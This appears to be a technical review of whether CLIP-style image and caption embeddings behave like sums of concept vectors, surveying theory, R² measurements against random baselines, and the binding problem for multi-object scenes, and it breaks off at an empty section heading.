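Independence is plausible for a photograph of one object, where someone can judge the colour without naming the object. It fails for a picture of a red car beside a blue house, which fits "red car" and "blue house" but not "blue car". For scenes with several objects, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that CLIP embeddings are roughly sums of one vector per object. Independence also fails for a clear-glass greenhouse, which fits "green house" but neither "green bike" nor "blue house".

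Training can't reproduce the statistics exactly, because embeddings with a few hundred dimensions can't represent arbitrary probabilities over millions of images and texts. Trager and colleagues also treat a score as the logarithm of the joint probability of an image and a caption, but according to *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024), the best possible score under CLIP's loss is their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information also subtracts the logarithm of the caption's probability.

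The difference matters if some compounds are more common than others. Suppose 40% of the captions in the grid are about red cars, 40% about blue houses, 10% about red houses and 10% about blue cars. Even if colour and object are independent given each image, the best scores depart from additivity by log 16, or about 2.8. At the cap on 1/τ, this departure is only 0.028 in cosine similarity.

This leftover is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which image best matches a caption. The 2024 paper by Trager and colleagues shows that if each factor of the caption has a separate effect on the relative probabilities of any two images, the interactions must be perpendicular to the differences between image embeddings. The interactions can still have a component that all images share. The effects can be separate even if colour and object aren't independent given the image, as long as the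 association between them is the same for every image.

In the 2024 paper, Trager and colleagues also tested the link between independence and sums by training a small transformer, the type of network that CLIP uses for text, to predict one variable from two others, each with ten values. When each input token was one factor and the factors were independent given the answer, the embeddings were roughly additive even before training and stayed so. When the researchers scrambled the pairs so that the factors no longer matched the tokens, additivity was absent at first and emerged with training. When the data had no independent factors, training destroyed the initial additivity. So training can create additivity, but when factors correspond to separate words in a caption, some of it comes from the architecture.

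### Weaker conditions on rankings

Classification requires a much weaker condition than full independence. Trager and colleagues call an image's probabilities mode-disentangled if the most likely value of each factor is the same whatever the other factors are. For example, if red scores higher than blue for both cars and houses, it also scores higher in the average over the two. When the probabilities are mode-disentangled, ideal words give the same top answer as the original embeddings.

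In the worked example, the image at (0.6, 0.8) meets this condition, and both the embeddings and the sums of parts give "red house" the highest score. For an image at (0.28, 0.96), red is more likely than blue for cars but less likely for houses. The embeddings give "blue house" the highest score, 4.12 against 3.72 for "red house". The sums leave out the small leftover, which is enough to put "red house" first instead, by 3.96 to 3.88.

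A stronger condition, order-disentanglement, requires the whole ranking of a factor's values to stay the same, not just the top-ranked one. If this holds for image embeddings that cover the entire unit sphere, the caption embeddings must be exact sums of their parts. But CLIP's image embeddings occupy only part of the sphere, so consistent rankings on real photographs don't prove that the caption embeddings are exact sums. For the same reason, ideal words can classify well even when the caption embeddings aren't very close to sums.

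### Sums as a condition for generalising

Uselis and colleagues give a different argument for sums, which applies to image embeddings and assumes nothing about how often concepts occur together. They ask what the embeddings must be like for a classifier trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all of them.

In their theorem, there are k concepts with two values each, and each of the $2^k$ combinations has one embedding. The image encoder is fixed. For each concept, gradient descent trains a linear classifier with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the right answer. The training set can be any set of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half of the total. The theorem also holds if the training sets are "crosses", which consist of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. It has three premises:

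- Divisibility: the classifiers can assign some region of the space to every combination. This takes at least k dimensions. In a plane, for instance, three straight boundaries create at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three concepts.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted set classify all the combinations correctly. This implies divisibility.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

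If all three hold, every embedding is a sum of one vector per concept, and the difference vectors of different concepts are perpendicular.

The proof uses the known fact that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. In a cross centred on a red thing, only one example is blue, so it must be among the nearest to the boundary. Every combination is the only example of its colour in some cross, and by stability all the crosses lead to the same classifier. All red things therefore get one score and all blue things another, whatever their other properties.

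The max-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line from the lone example to the region spanned by the other class. Uselis and colleagues compare two neighbouring crosses to show that this line ends at the combination that differs from the lone example only in colour. The step from red to blue is therefore the same vector everywhere, which is the condition for additivity. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so the shape step is perpendicular to the colour step.

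The conclusion does not hold for the car and house example, so some premise must fail there too. With two concepts, a permitted training set contains three of the four combinations. If we train a colour classifier on red car, red house and blue house, its boundary runs midway between red house (3, 3) and blue house (1, 4), the closest pair of different colours. This boundary is tilted and puts blue car (1, 1) on the red side. If we move blue house to (1, 3), the four points form a rectangle. Any three of them give the same vertical boundary, which classifies the fourth correctly.

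This illustrates the converse, which Uselis and colleagues also prove. If embeddings are additive and their factors are perpendicular, transfer is stable in this setting. A training set with more than half of the combinations must contain, for each concept, two combinations that differ only in that concept, and such a pair determines the correct boundary.

### How much depends on the premises

The theorem relies heavily on stability, because perfect linear classification alone doesn't imply that embeddings are sums. In the original example, a vertical line at 2 separates red from blue even though the embeddings aren't additive. Uselis and colleagues construct cases with perfect classification and an R² as low as 0.32. Without stability, some concept values can occupy arbitrarily thin regions, and retraining on other combinations can change all the boundaries.

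But stability is also a very demanding assumption. It requires the probabilities for every input to be identical across training sets, even crosses, which contain only one example of the rarer value of each concept. Gradient descent on separable data also keeps increasing the weights, so the probabilities depend on when training stops. The proof avoids this by comparing classifiers at a standard scale, where the nearest examples score +1 and −1. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and leave an approximate version to future work. Without that version, we can't infer how close to additive the embeddings should be in a model that generalises fairly well.

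The theorem's training procedure also differs from how people train and use CLIP. Developers train the encoder once, on one dataset, and the text embeddings used as zero-shot classifiers need not be max-margin solutions for any set of images. However, when Uselis and colleagues trained networks from scratch in synthetic experiments, additivity and perpendicular factors did emerge, especially with many concepts.

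The restriction to linear readouts fits zero-shot classification, which is linear. It is also necessary, because a sufficiently flexible classifier could memorise the right answer for every combination as long as no two had the same embedding. If a system has a non-linear classifier, we can treat all but its last layer as part of the encoder, but the theorem then applies only to the vectors that enter the last layer and gives no reason to expect sums in earlier layers. For embeddings of length 1, exact additivity already implies that the factors are perpendicular, so this is not a separate prediction.

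The proof covers only concepts with two values, and real concepts usually have more. One could apply it to two values of each concept at a time, because the full grid is additive if every such small grid is. But the premises would then have to hold for classifiers trained on each small grid, rather than for one classifier trained to choose among all the colours. Uselis and colleagues treat the extension to many values as a natural hypothesis and test it on real models.

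They also prove a simpler result that allows any number of values and does not assume stability or gradient descent. Suppose that the text vector for "red" gives one fixed score to every image of something red and a lower fixed score to every other image, and that the same two scores apply to all other concept values. Then one can replace the image embeddings with sums of parts without changing the scores. Such uniform scores require at least $1 + k(n-1)$ dimensions for k concepts with n values each. For 100 concepts with ten values each, this is 901, more than the 768 dimensions of a common CLIP model. Additivity alone can require far fewer dimensions, because the vectors for the values of one concept can all lie on a line.

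## How much of real embeddings a sum of parts explains

The embeddings of real captions and photographs are not exact sums of parts, so researchers measure how close they come. The usual measure is R², the share of the embeddings' variance that the best-fitting sums reproduce. An R² of 0.6 is not good evidence of structure on a small grid of concept combinations, because random vectors score just as high.

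### What random vectors score

Suppose that a grid has N compounds, that its factors have $n_1, \ldots, n_k$ values, and that every compound gets an independent random vector. On average, the additive fit explains a share of

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(n_i - 1)}{N-1}.$$

Each coordinate of the embeddings is a list of N numbers, which can vary in N − 1 independent ways after we subtract the mean. The fit can reproduce $n_i - 1$ of these for each factor, because a factor's effects must sum to zero. Random noise spreads evenly over all N − 1, so the fit captures a proportional share of it.

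| Grid | Compounds | Average R² of random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 16 × 12 (UT Zappos) | 192 | 0.14 |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 0.10 |
| 115 × 245 (MIT-States) | 28,175 | 0.01 |

The chance level falls quickly as the grid grows, because the number of compounds is the product of the factor sizes, while the number of free parameters in the fit grows only with their sum. On a 2 × 3 grid, the chance level is 0.6, so an R² of 0.8 is only halfway between chance and a perfect fit. Trager and colleagues use 2 × 3 and 2 × 2 × 2 grids for the three-dimensional plots in which caption embeddings form neat prisms and boxes.

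They also compared trained and untrained text encoders on larger grids. For MIT-States captions, the mean squared leftover after the additive fit was 0.23 with the trained encoder and only 0.04 with random weights, from which they conclude that embeddings are already compositional before training. But an untrained encoder also places all captions closer together. As a share of the average squared distance between two captions, the leftover was 29% with training and 40% without. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoe photographs, it was 28% and 71%. So by this measure training did make the captions more additive. (The ratios are only a rough guide. If both figures are mean squared distances, a least-squares fit can't leave more than half, so 71% should be impossible.)

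Repeated words explain some of the structure in the untrained encoder. Captions such as "red car" and "blue car" form rough parallelograms in plots even with random weights. "King", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" share no words, nor do countries and their capitals, and both sets form a regular arrangement only after training. The measured fit is also worse for grids that include idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple".

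### Classifying with sums instead of captions

If a caption's embedding is nearly the sum of vectors for its parts, one should be able to classify images with those sums. Trager and colleagues tested this with CLIP ViT-L/14 on two datasets that label each photograph with an attribute and an object. The standard method compares each image with a caption for every possible pair, which takes 28,175 text vectors on MIT-States, one of the two datasets. With ideal words, a pair's score is the attribute's score plus the object's score plus a constant, so one can choose the best attribute and the best object separately, using 115 + 245 = 360 vectors. A third method also uses 360 vectors but takes them from captions that specify only the attribute or only the object, such as "image of a rusty object" and "image of a bucket".

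| Text vectors | MIT-States: pair | Attribute | Object | UT Zappos: pair | Attribute | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| Separate captions | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

On MIT-States, ideal words give better predictions than the captions from which they were computed. This is evidence against exact additivity, because if the captions were exact sums, the two methods would give identical answers for every image. The leftovers must therefore be large enough to change many predictions, and on this dataset removing them improves the results overall. One likely reason is that most of the 28,175 pairs never occur in the test images, so the full captions include thousands of odd combinations that can score highest by accident. Separate captions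 also avoid this problem, and they account for more than half of the improvement.

On UT Zappos, ideal words have lower pair accuracy than full captions, even though they identify the attribute more often. If attribute and object errors were independent, the full captions would get both right on about 9.5% of images (17.1% of 55.7%), but they do so on 12.4%. For ideal words, the same calculation gives 10.6%, close to the actual 10.8%. The sums seem to lose some information that the full captions contain about which materials go with which kinds of shoe.

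Accuracy is an indirect measure of geometry because it depends only on which text vector scores highest, not on how much of each embedding the sum of parts leaves unexplained.

### A survey of trained image encoders

Uselis and colleagues measured additivity directly in the image embeddings of CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP, MetaCLIP and DINO models. They used three datasets that include every combination of their factors: dSprites, MPI3D (photographs of small objects held by a robot arm) and PUG-Animal (computer-rendered animals that vary in background, size and texture). Each dataset has between 39,168 and 180,000 combinations, so an additive model fitted to random vectors would have an R² below 0.4%.

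An image embedding encodes much more than the labelled factors, so they first trained a linear classifier for each factor and kept only the part of the embedding that these classifiers use. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* gives a theoretical reason for this kind of step. If each factor of an image affects only the matching factor of its caption, only the part of the image embedding that lies along differences between captions must be additive.

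Next, they whitened the embeddings, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Suppose that $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the j-th of m perpendicular axes, chosen so that the embeddings' coordinates on different axes are uncorrelated, and that $r_j$ is the share of that variance explained by the sums. Then

$$R^2_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j r_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad R^2_{\text{whitened}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j r_j.$$

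The axes with the most variance dominate the ordinary R² score. In a two-dimensional illustration by Uselis and colleagues, the embeddings contain no information about one of the two concepts, yet the ordinary R² is 0.991 because the other concept accounts for almost all the variance. Whitening lowers it to 0.564. In another illustration, where a concept is mixed with noise, whitening lowers the score from 0.813 to 0.509. Exactly additive embeddings score 1 with or without whitening.

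Unwhitened scores are therefore higher than whitened ones whenever the strongest directions are also the most additive. They are still valid, because CLIP compares embeddings without whitening them, so the strong directions have more influence on its cosine similarities. But a high unwhitened score may reflect only one or two prominent concepts.

The trained models' whitened R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 and varied little between models. The baseline, an OpenCLIP network with random weights, scored between 0.12 and 0.42 depending on the dataset. Every trained model beat the baseline on every dataset, so training makes image embeddings more additive. But the baseline scored far above random vectors, so much of its score comes from regularities in the images and the architecture, and perhaps from keeping only the directions that the classifiers use. On the dataset where the baseline reached 0.42,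 training added less than 0.2.

#### Additivity and unseen combinations

Models with a higher R² were also better at recognising factors in combinations that the classifiers hadn't been trained on. Uselis and colleagues found this correlation whether they trained the classifiers on 0.1% of the combinations or on 99.9%, though it flattened on dSprites and MPI3D when most models were almost perfectly accurate.

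The correlation does not show that additivity causes the better generalisation, because training on more or better data could improve both. Both measurements also depend on the same classifiers, which determine the accuracy and which part of the embedding enters the R². Poor classifiers would pick out noisy directions and lower both numbers. Consistent with this, the R² of a given model rose as its classifiers got more training data.

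Uselis and colleagues also ran a version that used CLIP-style text embeddings in place of trained classifiers. One dataset was ImageNet-AO, which has images of unusual adjective–noun combinations. They kept 80 adjectives and 80 nouns, with 3,243 images in total, so many of the 6,400 possible pairs had no image. Because averaging gives biased results when combinations are missing, they found the concept vectors by solving a system of linear equations. Models with more additive embeddings were again more accurate. The untrained network's R² was below 0.1, not far from the 0.05 expected of random vectors.

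#### How perpendicular the factors are

Vectors for different factors are nearly perpendicular in the trained models, as the theorem of Uselis and colleagues predicts. The average absolute cosine between them is about 0.1, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 between vectors for different values of the same factor.

Part of this contrast follows from the mathematics. The vectors for each factor sum to zero, so if a factor has two values, such as small and large, their vectors are exact opposites, with an absolute cosine of 1. If it has three values whose vectors are equally long, the absolute cosine between any two is 0.5. Several factors in these datasets have only two or three values. Other factors are ordered, and their vectors lie close to a line. For example, one dimension captures at least 95% of the variance among the vectors for the six sizes in dSprites.

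ImageNet-AO is a fairer test because 80 vectors can sum to zero while being almost perpendicular to one another. The contrast there was much smaller. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the average was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective. In the untrained network, all three were about 0.49, so training spreads the concept vectors apart, both within a factor and between factors.

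#### What the sums leave out

Roughly half of the whitened variance remains unexplained. Uselis and colleagues found it spread over many directions, with none dominant, and concluded that it has no particular structure. But whitening almost guarantees such a spread. If about 40 directions have equal variance and half of the total is left over, no single direction can hold more than about 5% of the leftover. Interactions between dozens of factor values would also be spread over many directions.

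In ImageNet-AO, the images that the sums fit best had an R² above 0.75 and clearly showed both the adjective and the noun. The worst-fitting images had an R² below 0.1, and a few of them were mislabelled, including an orangutan labelled as a gorilla.

### Decomposing photographs along the sphere

Everyday photographs are harder to decompose than captions or rendered scenes. A compound may have hundreds of photographs or none, and each photograph shows much besides the labelled attribute and object. Berasi and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only Text*, deal with this using the curved version of the decomposition, which works with arrows in a flat space that touches the sphere at a central point μ. An embedding u at an angle θ from μ becomes the arrow

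$$\mathrm{Log}_\mu(u) = \theta\,\frac{u - (u\cdot\mu)\,\mu}{\|u - (u\cdot\mu)\,\mu\|},$$

and an arrow v leads back to the point

$$\mathrm{Exp}_\mu(v) = \cos(\|v\|)\,\mu + \sin(\|v\|)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The method finds μ by starting from the ordinary mean, scaled to length 1. It converts all embeddings to arrows from that point, moves the point along the average arrow, and repeats until the average is practically zero, which took three to five rounds. It then averages the arrows of each compound's photographs, giving more weight to photographs that CLIP matches more strongly to the compound's caption. The method calculates the attribute and object vectors from these averages, and their sums also predict compounds that have no photographs.

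The curvature is large enough to matter in MIT-States, where the photographs' embeddings are on average 0.78 radians (45 degrees) from the centre, μ. At that angle, the arrow has length 0.78, while the straight-line displacement perpendicular to μ is 0.70. The furthest photograph is at 80 degrees, within the 90-degree limit that guarantees a unique centre.

Berasi and colleagues used the predicted embeddings to classify photographs, including those of pairs with no training examples. The last column in the table is the area under the curve showing the trade-off between accuracy on seen and unseen pairs.

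| Dataset | Class vectors | Attribute | Object | Unseen pairs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Zappos | CLIP captions | 24.1% | 58.3% | 45.7% | 4.4 |
| UT Zappos | Sums from photographs | 36.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 13.9 |
| MIT-States | CLIP captions | 33.0% | 52.1% | 45.3% | 11.1 |
| MIT-States | Sums from photographs | 28.1% | 45.3% | 36.1% | 8.6 |

The result for unseen shoes is good evidence that concept vectors carry over to new combinations, since no photographs of those pairs went into the sums. It isn't a pure test of additivity, because the sums used about 23,000 labelled photographs and the captions used none. On MIT-States, the sums had a similar advantage of about 30,000 photographs but still did worse than captions. This may be because shoes photographed as products differ mainly in material and type, whereas "mossy" or "folded" can look very different from one object to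 the next. Weighting the photographs by CLIP's scores helped only slightly, raising the area from 13.6 to 13.9 on UT Zappos and from 8.2 to 8.6 on MIT-States.

To see how much the geometry matters, they also decomposed the embeddings of MERU, a CLIP-like model that uses hyperbolic space, which curves the opposite way from a sphere. Ignoring the curvature reduced the area from 4.7 to 0.7 on UT Zappos and from 3.3 to 1.4 on MIT-States. Vaish and colleagues build on this method and note that one can project a test photograph into the flat space and compare it with "blue" and "square" separately.

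Concept vectors computed from photographs also encode whatever usually appears with the concept. When Berasi and colleagues used a generator to turn sums of these vectors into pictures, adding "boat" also added water, even in a desert, and "tiger" plus "horse" produced something close to a zebra. A grid of captions partly avoids this problem because it pairs every object with every attribute equally often.

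### Objects and backgrounds

Pasting objects onto backgrounds gives a balanced grid of images. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, made 300,000 such composites from random objects and random scenes. They embedded the object alone, the background alone and the composite, scaled each embedding to length 1, and computed the cosine between the composite and the sum of the other two:

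$$S = \cos(v_{a,b},\; v_a + v_b).$$

With the ViT-B/16 architecture, SigLIP 2 scored 0.91 and CLIP 0.82. Encoders trained on labelled images scored 0.72 and 0.75, and two trained on images alone scored 0.66 (DINOv2) and 0.73 (MAE). Zaazou and Thomas interpret these scores as a sign that CLIP-style models are unusually additive.

The scores are difficult to compare, however, because nobody subtracted the mean embedding first. The embeddings of a CLIP-style model all lie in a fairly narrow cone, so even unrelated images have a high cosine. If three embeddings all have the same cosine s with one another, the third has a score of

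$$S_0 = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s}}$$

against the sum of the other two, although it isn't composed of them. With s = 0.7, that is already 0.76.

Zaazou and Thomas report s for text encoders but not for images. They compared the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a bird, swamp" with the sum of the embeddings of the captions for "bird" and "swamp". From s, we can calculate what an unrelated caption would score.

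| Text encoder | Cosine between the two parts | Score of the joint caption | Score of an unrelated caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BERT (text only) | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

CLIP's joint captions are clearly closer to the sum than unrelated captions would be. But the larger SigLIP 2 model exceeds its baseline by only 0.05, a slightly smaller margin than BERT's. Zaazou and Thomas use BERT as their example of a non-additive encoder and word2vec, which scores 0.99, as their example of an additive one. But word2vec can't encode phrases, so its phrase vector is presumably an average of the two word vectors, which would guarantee a score near 1.

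They also use additivity to make encoders ignore backgrounds. They paste an object onto many random backgrounds, average the embeddings, and fine-tune the encoder to output this average for every composite. They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, with training data in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background exceeded 90%, compared with 51% for the original CLIP model. In an earlier, simpler version, Trager and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each bird's captions over the backgrounds, which raised accuracy on the hardest combination from 45% to 65% without any training.

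These methods are useful, but they would work even if embeddings were far from additive. Averaging over random backgrounds removes both the background's separate effect and its interactions with the object, however large those interactions are. Zaazou and Thomas report that the remaining background variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K for K backgrounds and take this as confirmation, but the variance of any average of K independent samples shrinks this way.

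### Sums of words from a vocabulary

A grid requires labelled factors, which most photographs don't have. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRACE, a method that instead expresses each image embedding using the text embeddings of a fixed vocabulary of concepts. GRACE computes the cosine between the image embedding and each concept's text embedding. A small neural network scales down the cosines of less relevant concepts, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. GRACE then adds up the text embeddings with these weights. Because image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, it also applies the same learned rotation to every image's sum.

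Peirone and colleagues train GRACE to keep each reconstruction closer to its own original than to other images, and to preserve the similarities between images. They don't require the reconstruction to equal the original embedding, which they consider unattainable because images and texts are arranged differently. Other training terms favour using few concepts and giving similar weights to images of the same category. Their test therefore measures how well the reconstructions can replace the originals, not how much variance they explain.

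With CLIP ViT-B/32, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.9% to 48.0% when GRACE's reconstructions replaced the original embeddings. SpLiCE, an earlier method that fits the weights separately for each image, reached 42.9%. On datasets GRACE was not trained on, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 62.7% for food dishes and from 63.4% to 32.1% for flower species. The vocabulary came from ImageNet captions, so it may have lacked words that distinguish similar flowers. The losses could therefore come from missing words as well as from information that no sum of concepts can express.

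Discarding information sometimes helped. Peirone and colleagues also trained GRACE on video, with a vocabulary of 2,139 concepts, and tested how well it matched people's judgements of how similar two clips were. Similarity between the clips' concept weights had a correlation of 0.56 with those judgements, compared with 0.52 for the original encoder. The 50 largest weights made up 73% of the total, so a small part of the vocabulary was enough to describe a typical clip.

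GRACE is weaker evidence for additive structure than a fit on a grid. The additive decomposition uses the same "red" vector for every red thing, whereas GRACE can change each concept's weight from image to image. The network that adjusts these weights receives the whole embedding, so its non-linear processing may account for some of what the reconstructions preserve.

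## Which attribute belongs to which object: what addition loses

A sum of concept vectors can record which concepts a scene contains, but not which attribute belongs to which object. Researchers call linking attributes to objects "binding". Binding is only a problem when a scene has two or more objects, so experiments on single objects don't test it.

### Why the pairing disappears

Suppose that a scene's embedding is the sum of one vector for each concept in it. A red cube with a blue sphere then gets the same embedding as a blue cube with a red sphere, because the order of addition doesn't matter:

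$$a_{red} + b_{cube} + a_{blue} + b_{sphere} = a_{blue} + b_{cube} + a_{red} + b_{sphere}.$$

No classifier, however complex, can separate the two scenes, because it receives the same input for both. There are n! ways to pair n colours with n shapes, so with five objects, 120 different scenes would share one embedding.

A sum of one vector per object can keep the pairing, provided that the object vectors are not themselves exact sums of concepts. The two scenes then differ by

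$$(z_{red,cube} + z_{blue,sphere}) - (z_{blue,cube} + z_{red,sphere}),$$

which is four times the interaction defined earlier for the car and house example. In that example, red car plus blue house is (4, 5), and blue car plus red house is (4, 4). The leftovers there made up only 2% of the variance, but they are all that separates the two scenes. An R² of 1 for single objects would make binding impossible in a sum of this kind, while an R² of 0.98 leaves room for it.

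### What CLIP does with two objects

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. When an image showed one object, CLIP chose the correct label, such as "red cube", from five options 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the set of colour–shape combinations. On the hardest set, 83% of its wrong answers named the right shape but the wrong colour.

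The second test used pictures of two objects. For a red cube beside a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube". A model that recognised all four concepts but not their pairing would rate three labels equally and be right about 33% of the time. CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply, and none of the models Lewis and colleagues tested did clearly better than chance.

Some of those models replaced CLIP's text encoder with explicit rules for combining words. One represented each adjective as a matrix that multiplies the noun's vector, which can in principle bind the adjective to the noun. Even with single objects, its score fell from 99.98% on the combinations it was trained on to 0.9% on new ones. A model therefore needs both a representation that can encode the pairing and a learned rule that carries over to new combinations.

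Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) ran similar tests on photographs in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. A bag of words records which words occur but not their order. In 28,748 cases, the model had to choose between a caption such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and the same caption with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 23,937 cases tested relations, such as telling "the dog is behind the tree" from "the tree is behind the dog". CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

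Even these scores may be too high because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, one can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without looking at the picture. A third test presented each caption with four reorderings of its words, many of them ungrammatical. Flava, one of four models in the study, scored below the 20% expected by chance.

Shuffling the words of every caption barely reduced most models' ability to match images with captions in standard tests. This suggests to Yuksekgonul and colleagues that models may fail to learn which attribute belongs to which object because training rarely requires it. The other captions in a training batch usually mention different things, so a model can find the right one from a list of concepts. A caption with the attributes swapped would force the model to use the pairing, but such captions rarely end up in the same batch by chance.

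Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model, NegCLIP, with reordered captions as extra wrong answers. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) later found that NegCLIP scored 72% on the attribute test and CLIP about 62%. But on a four-way binding test with rendered objects, both models scored about 22%, slightly below chance. The improvement may be specific to captions like those in the fine-tuning data.

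### Binding information within each modality

These tests compare an image with a text, so a failure could come from either embedding or from the comparison. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, examined the two embeddings separately. They first confirmed that CLIP fails to distinguish a correct caption from one with swapped attributes. It scored 56% on CLEVR, a dataset of rendered shapes, and 50% on PUG:SPARE, a dataset of rendered animals in which position gives no clue to colour.

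They then trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that take fixed embeddings as input. Each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube, in scenes with two objects. On new scenes, the probes were right 95% to 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions.

Koishigarina and colleagues report a chance level of 12%, which is too low a baseline. A probe that could detect both colours in the scene, but not which object had which, would be right half the time. Their control is a better baseline. They trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. CLIP's embeddings contain binding information, but probes on them beat the control by much less than they beat 12%.

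It may seem strange that both embeddings contain the pairing and the comparison still fails. To see how this can happen, let T be the embedding of the caption "red cube and blue sphere" minus that of the caption with the colours swapped. CLIP picks the first caption for an image u if $u \cdot T > 0$. Write the embeddings of the two matching images as m + d and m − d, where d carries the pairing. Their scores are

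$$m\cdot T + d\cdot T \quad\text{and}\quad m\cdot T - d\cdot T.$$

If d is perpendicular to T, both images get the same score and therefore the same caption, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Accuracy is then exactly 50%, even if d and T are both long enough for a probe to detect easily.

On this account, turning T towards d should help. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single linear map on captions with swapped attributes and applied it to the text embeddings, leaving both encoders unchanged. Performance improved on three benchmarks of real photographs. The map couldn't have created the pairing of attributes with objects, so the improvement is good evidence that both embeddings already contained some of that pairing.

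Images with only two objects are an easy case. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much binding information survives in crowded images, each showing 18 objects chosen from 64 combinations of colour and shape. Specifying which objects were present took 39.9 bits, of which 7.0 specified which colours and shapes occurred and 32.9 specified how they were paired. The table shows how much of the pairing information different probes recovered from DINOv2, an image-only encoder.

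| Vectors | Probe | Pairing information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary vector | Linear | 0.3 bits | 1% |
| One summary vector | Quadratic | 12.5 bits | 38% |
| One summary vector | Deep network | 13.9 bits | 42% |
| One vector per image patch | Attention, then quadratic | 31.0 bits | 94% |

A quadratic probe uses products of pairs of coordinates. With 18 objects, a linear probe recovers almost none of the pairing information from the summary vector, although more than a third of it is there in a form that a linear probe misses. Most of the rest is missing from the summary vector but still present in the patch vectors. Huang and colleagues also tested CLIP on similar images with up to seven colours and seven shapes, using its summary vector together with the average of its patch vectors. No figure is available for how much a deep network can recover from the summary vector alone,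 but the combined vectors held 48% of the pairing information in CLIP and 42% in DINOv2.

### Scenes as sums of objects

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* uses the geometry of the embeddings to explain why linear probes work with two objects. It computes a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it, then tries to reproduce each scene's embedding as the sum of its two object vectors. For comparison, it does the same with separate vectors for colours and shapes (or, for PUG:SPARE, colours and animals).

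The table gives the R² for captions and for PUG:SPARE images. The first number in each cell comes from using the same vector wherever an object appears, and the second comes from using a different vector for each position in the scene.

| Encoder | Sums of objects | Sums of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Untrained text | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.56 |
| CLIP image | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
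| Untrained image | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.34 |

Training makes scene embeddings more like sums of object vectors. The fit was just as good for DINOv2 (0.78 / 0.86), so it doesn't depend on learning from captions. But a scene embedding made only of concept vectors would also be a sum of object vectors, so the test for binding is how much object vectors improve the fit over concept vectors alone. With position-specific vectors, they raise R² by 8 points for CLIP's text encoder and 13 for its image encoder. In the untrained networks they raise it by 13 and 19, so training did not increase the improvement.

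#### Replacing one object

If a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' vectors, subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a green cube should change the cube without changing the sphere. The researchers made such edits and searched the whole dataset for the nearest scene. The candidates included the scene with the colours swapped and the original scene. Including the original avoids the main flaw of the word analogy tests. In CLEVR, the nearest scene was the intended one almost every time. When the researchers took the object vectors from pictures of single objects, 97% of the edits still succeeded.

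These figures are for scenes whose two objects share neither colour nor shape. When the objects shared one, as in a red cube beside a red sphere, success in CLEVR fell from 100% to 38% with CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 98% to 10% with the larger ViT-L/14. With vectors from single objects, it fell to 8% or less. The researchers suggest that a shared colour makes the objects' contributions overlap, so removing one object also removes part of the other. Weaker edits often worked better in such scenes. An object vector is therefore not always separable from the rest of the scene.

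The researchers also generated 625 more realistic pictures of pairs of objects, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. Edits led to the right picture among all 625 in 68% of cases, compared with 0.16% by chance. In a separate test without edits, they added the object vectors and compared the sum with four pictures, one of which had the patterns paired differently with the objects. The sum was closest to the right picture 81% of the time.

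#### Removing concepts or objects

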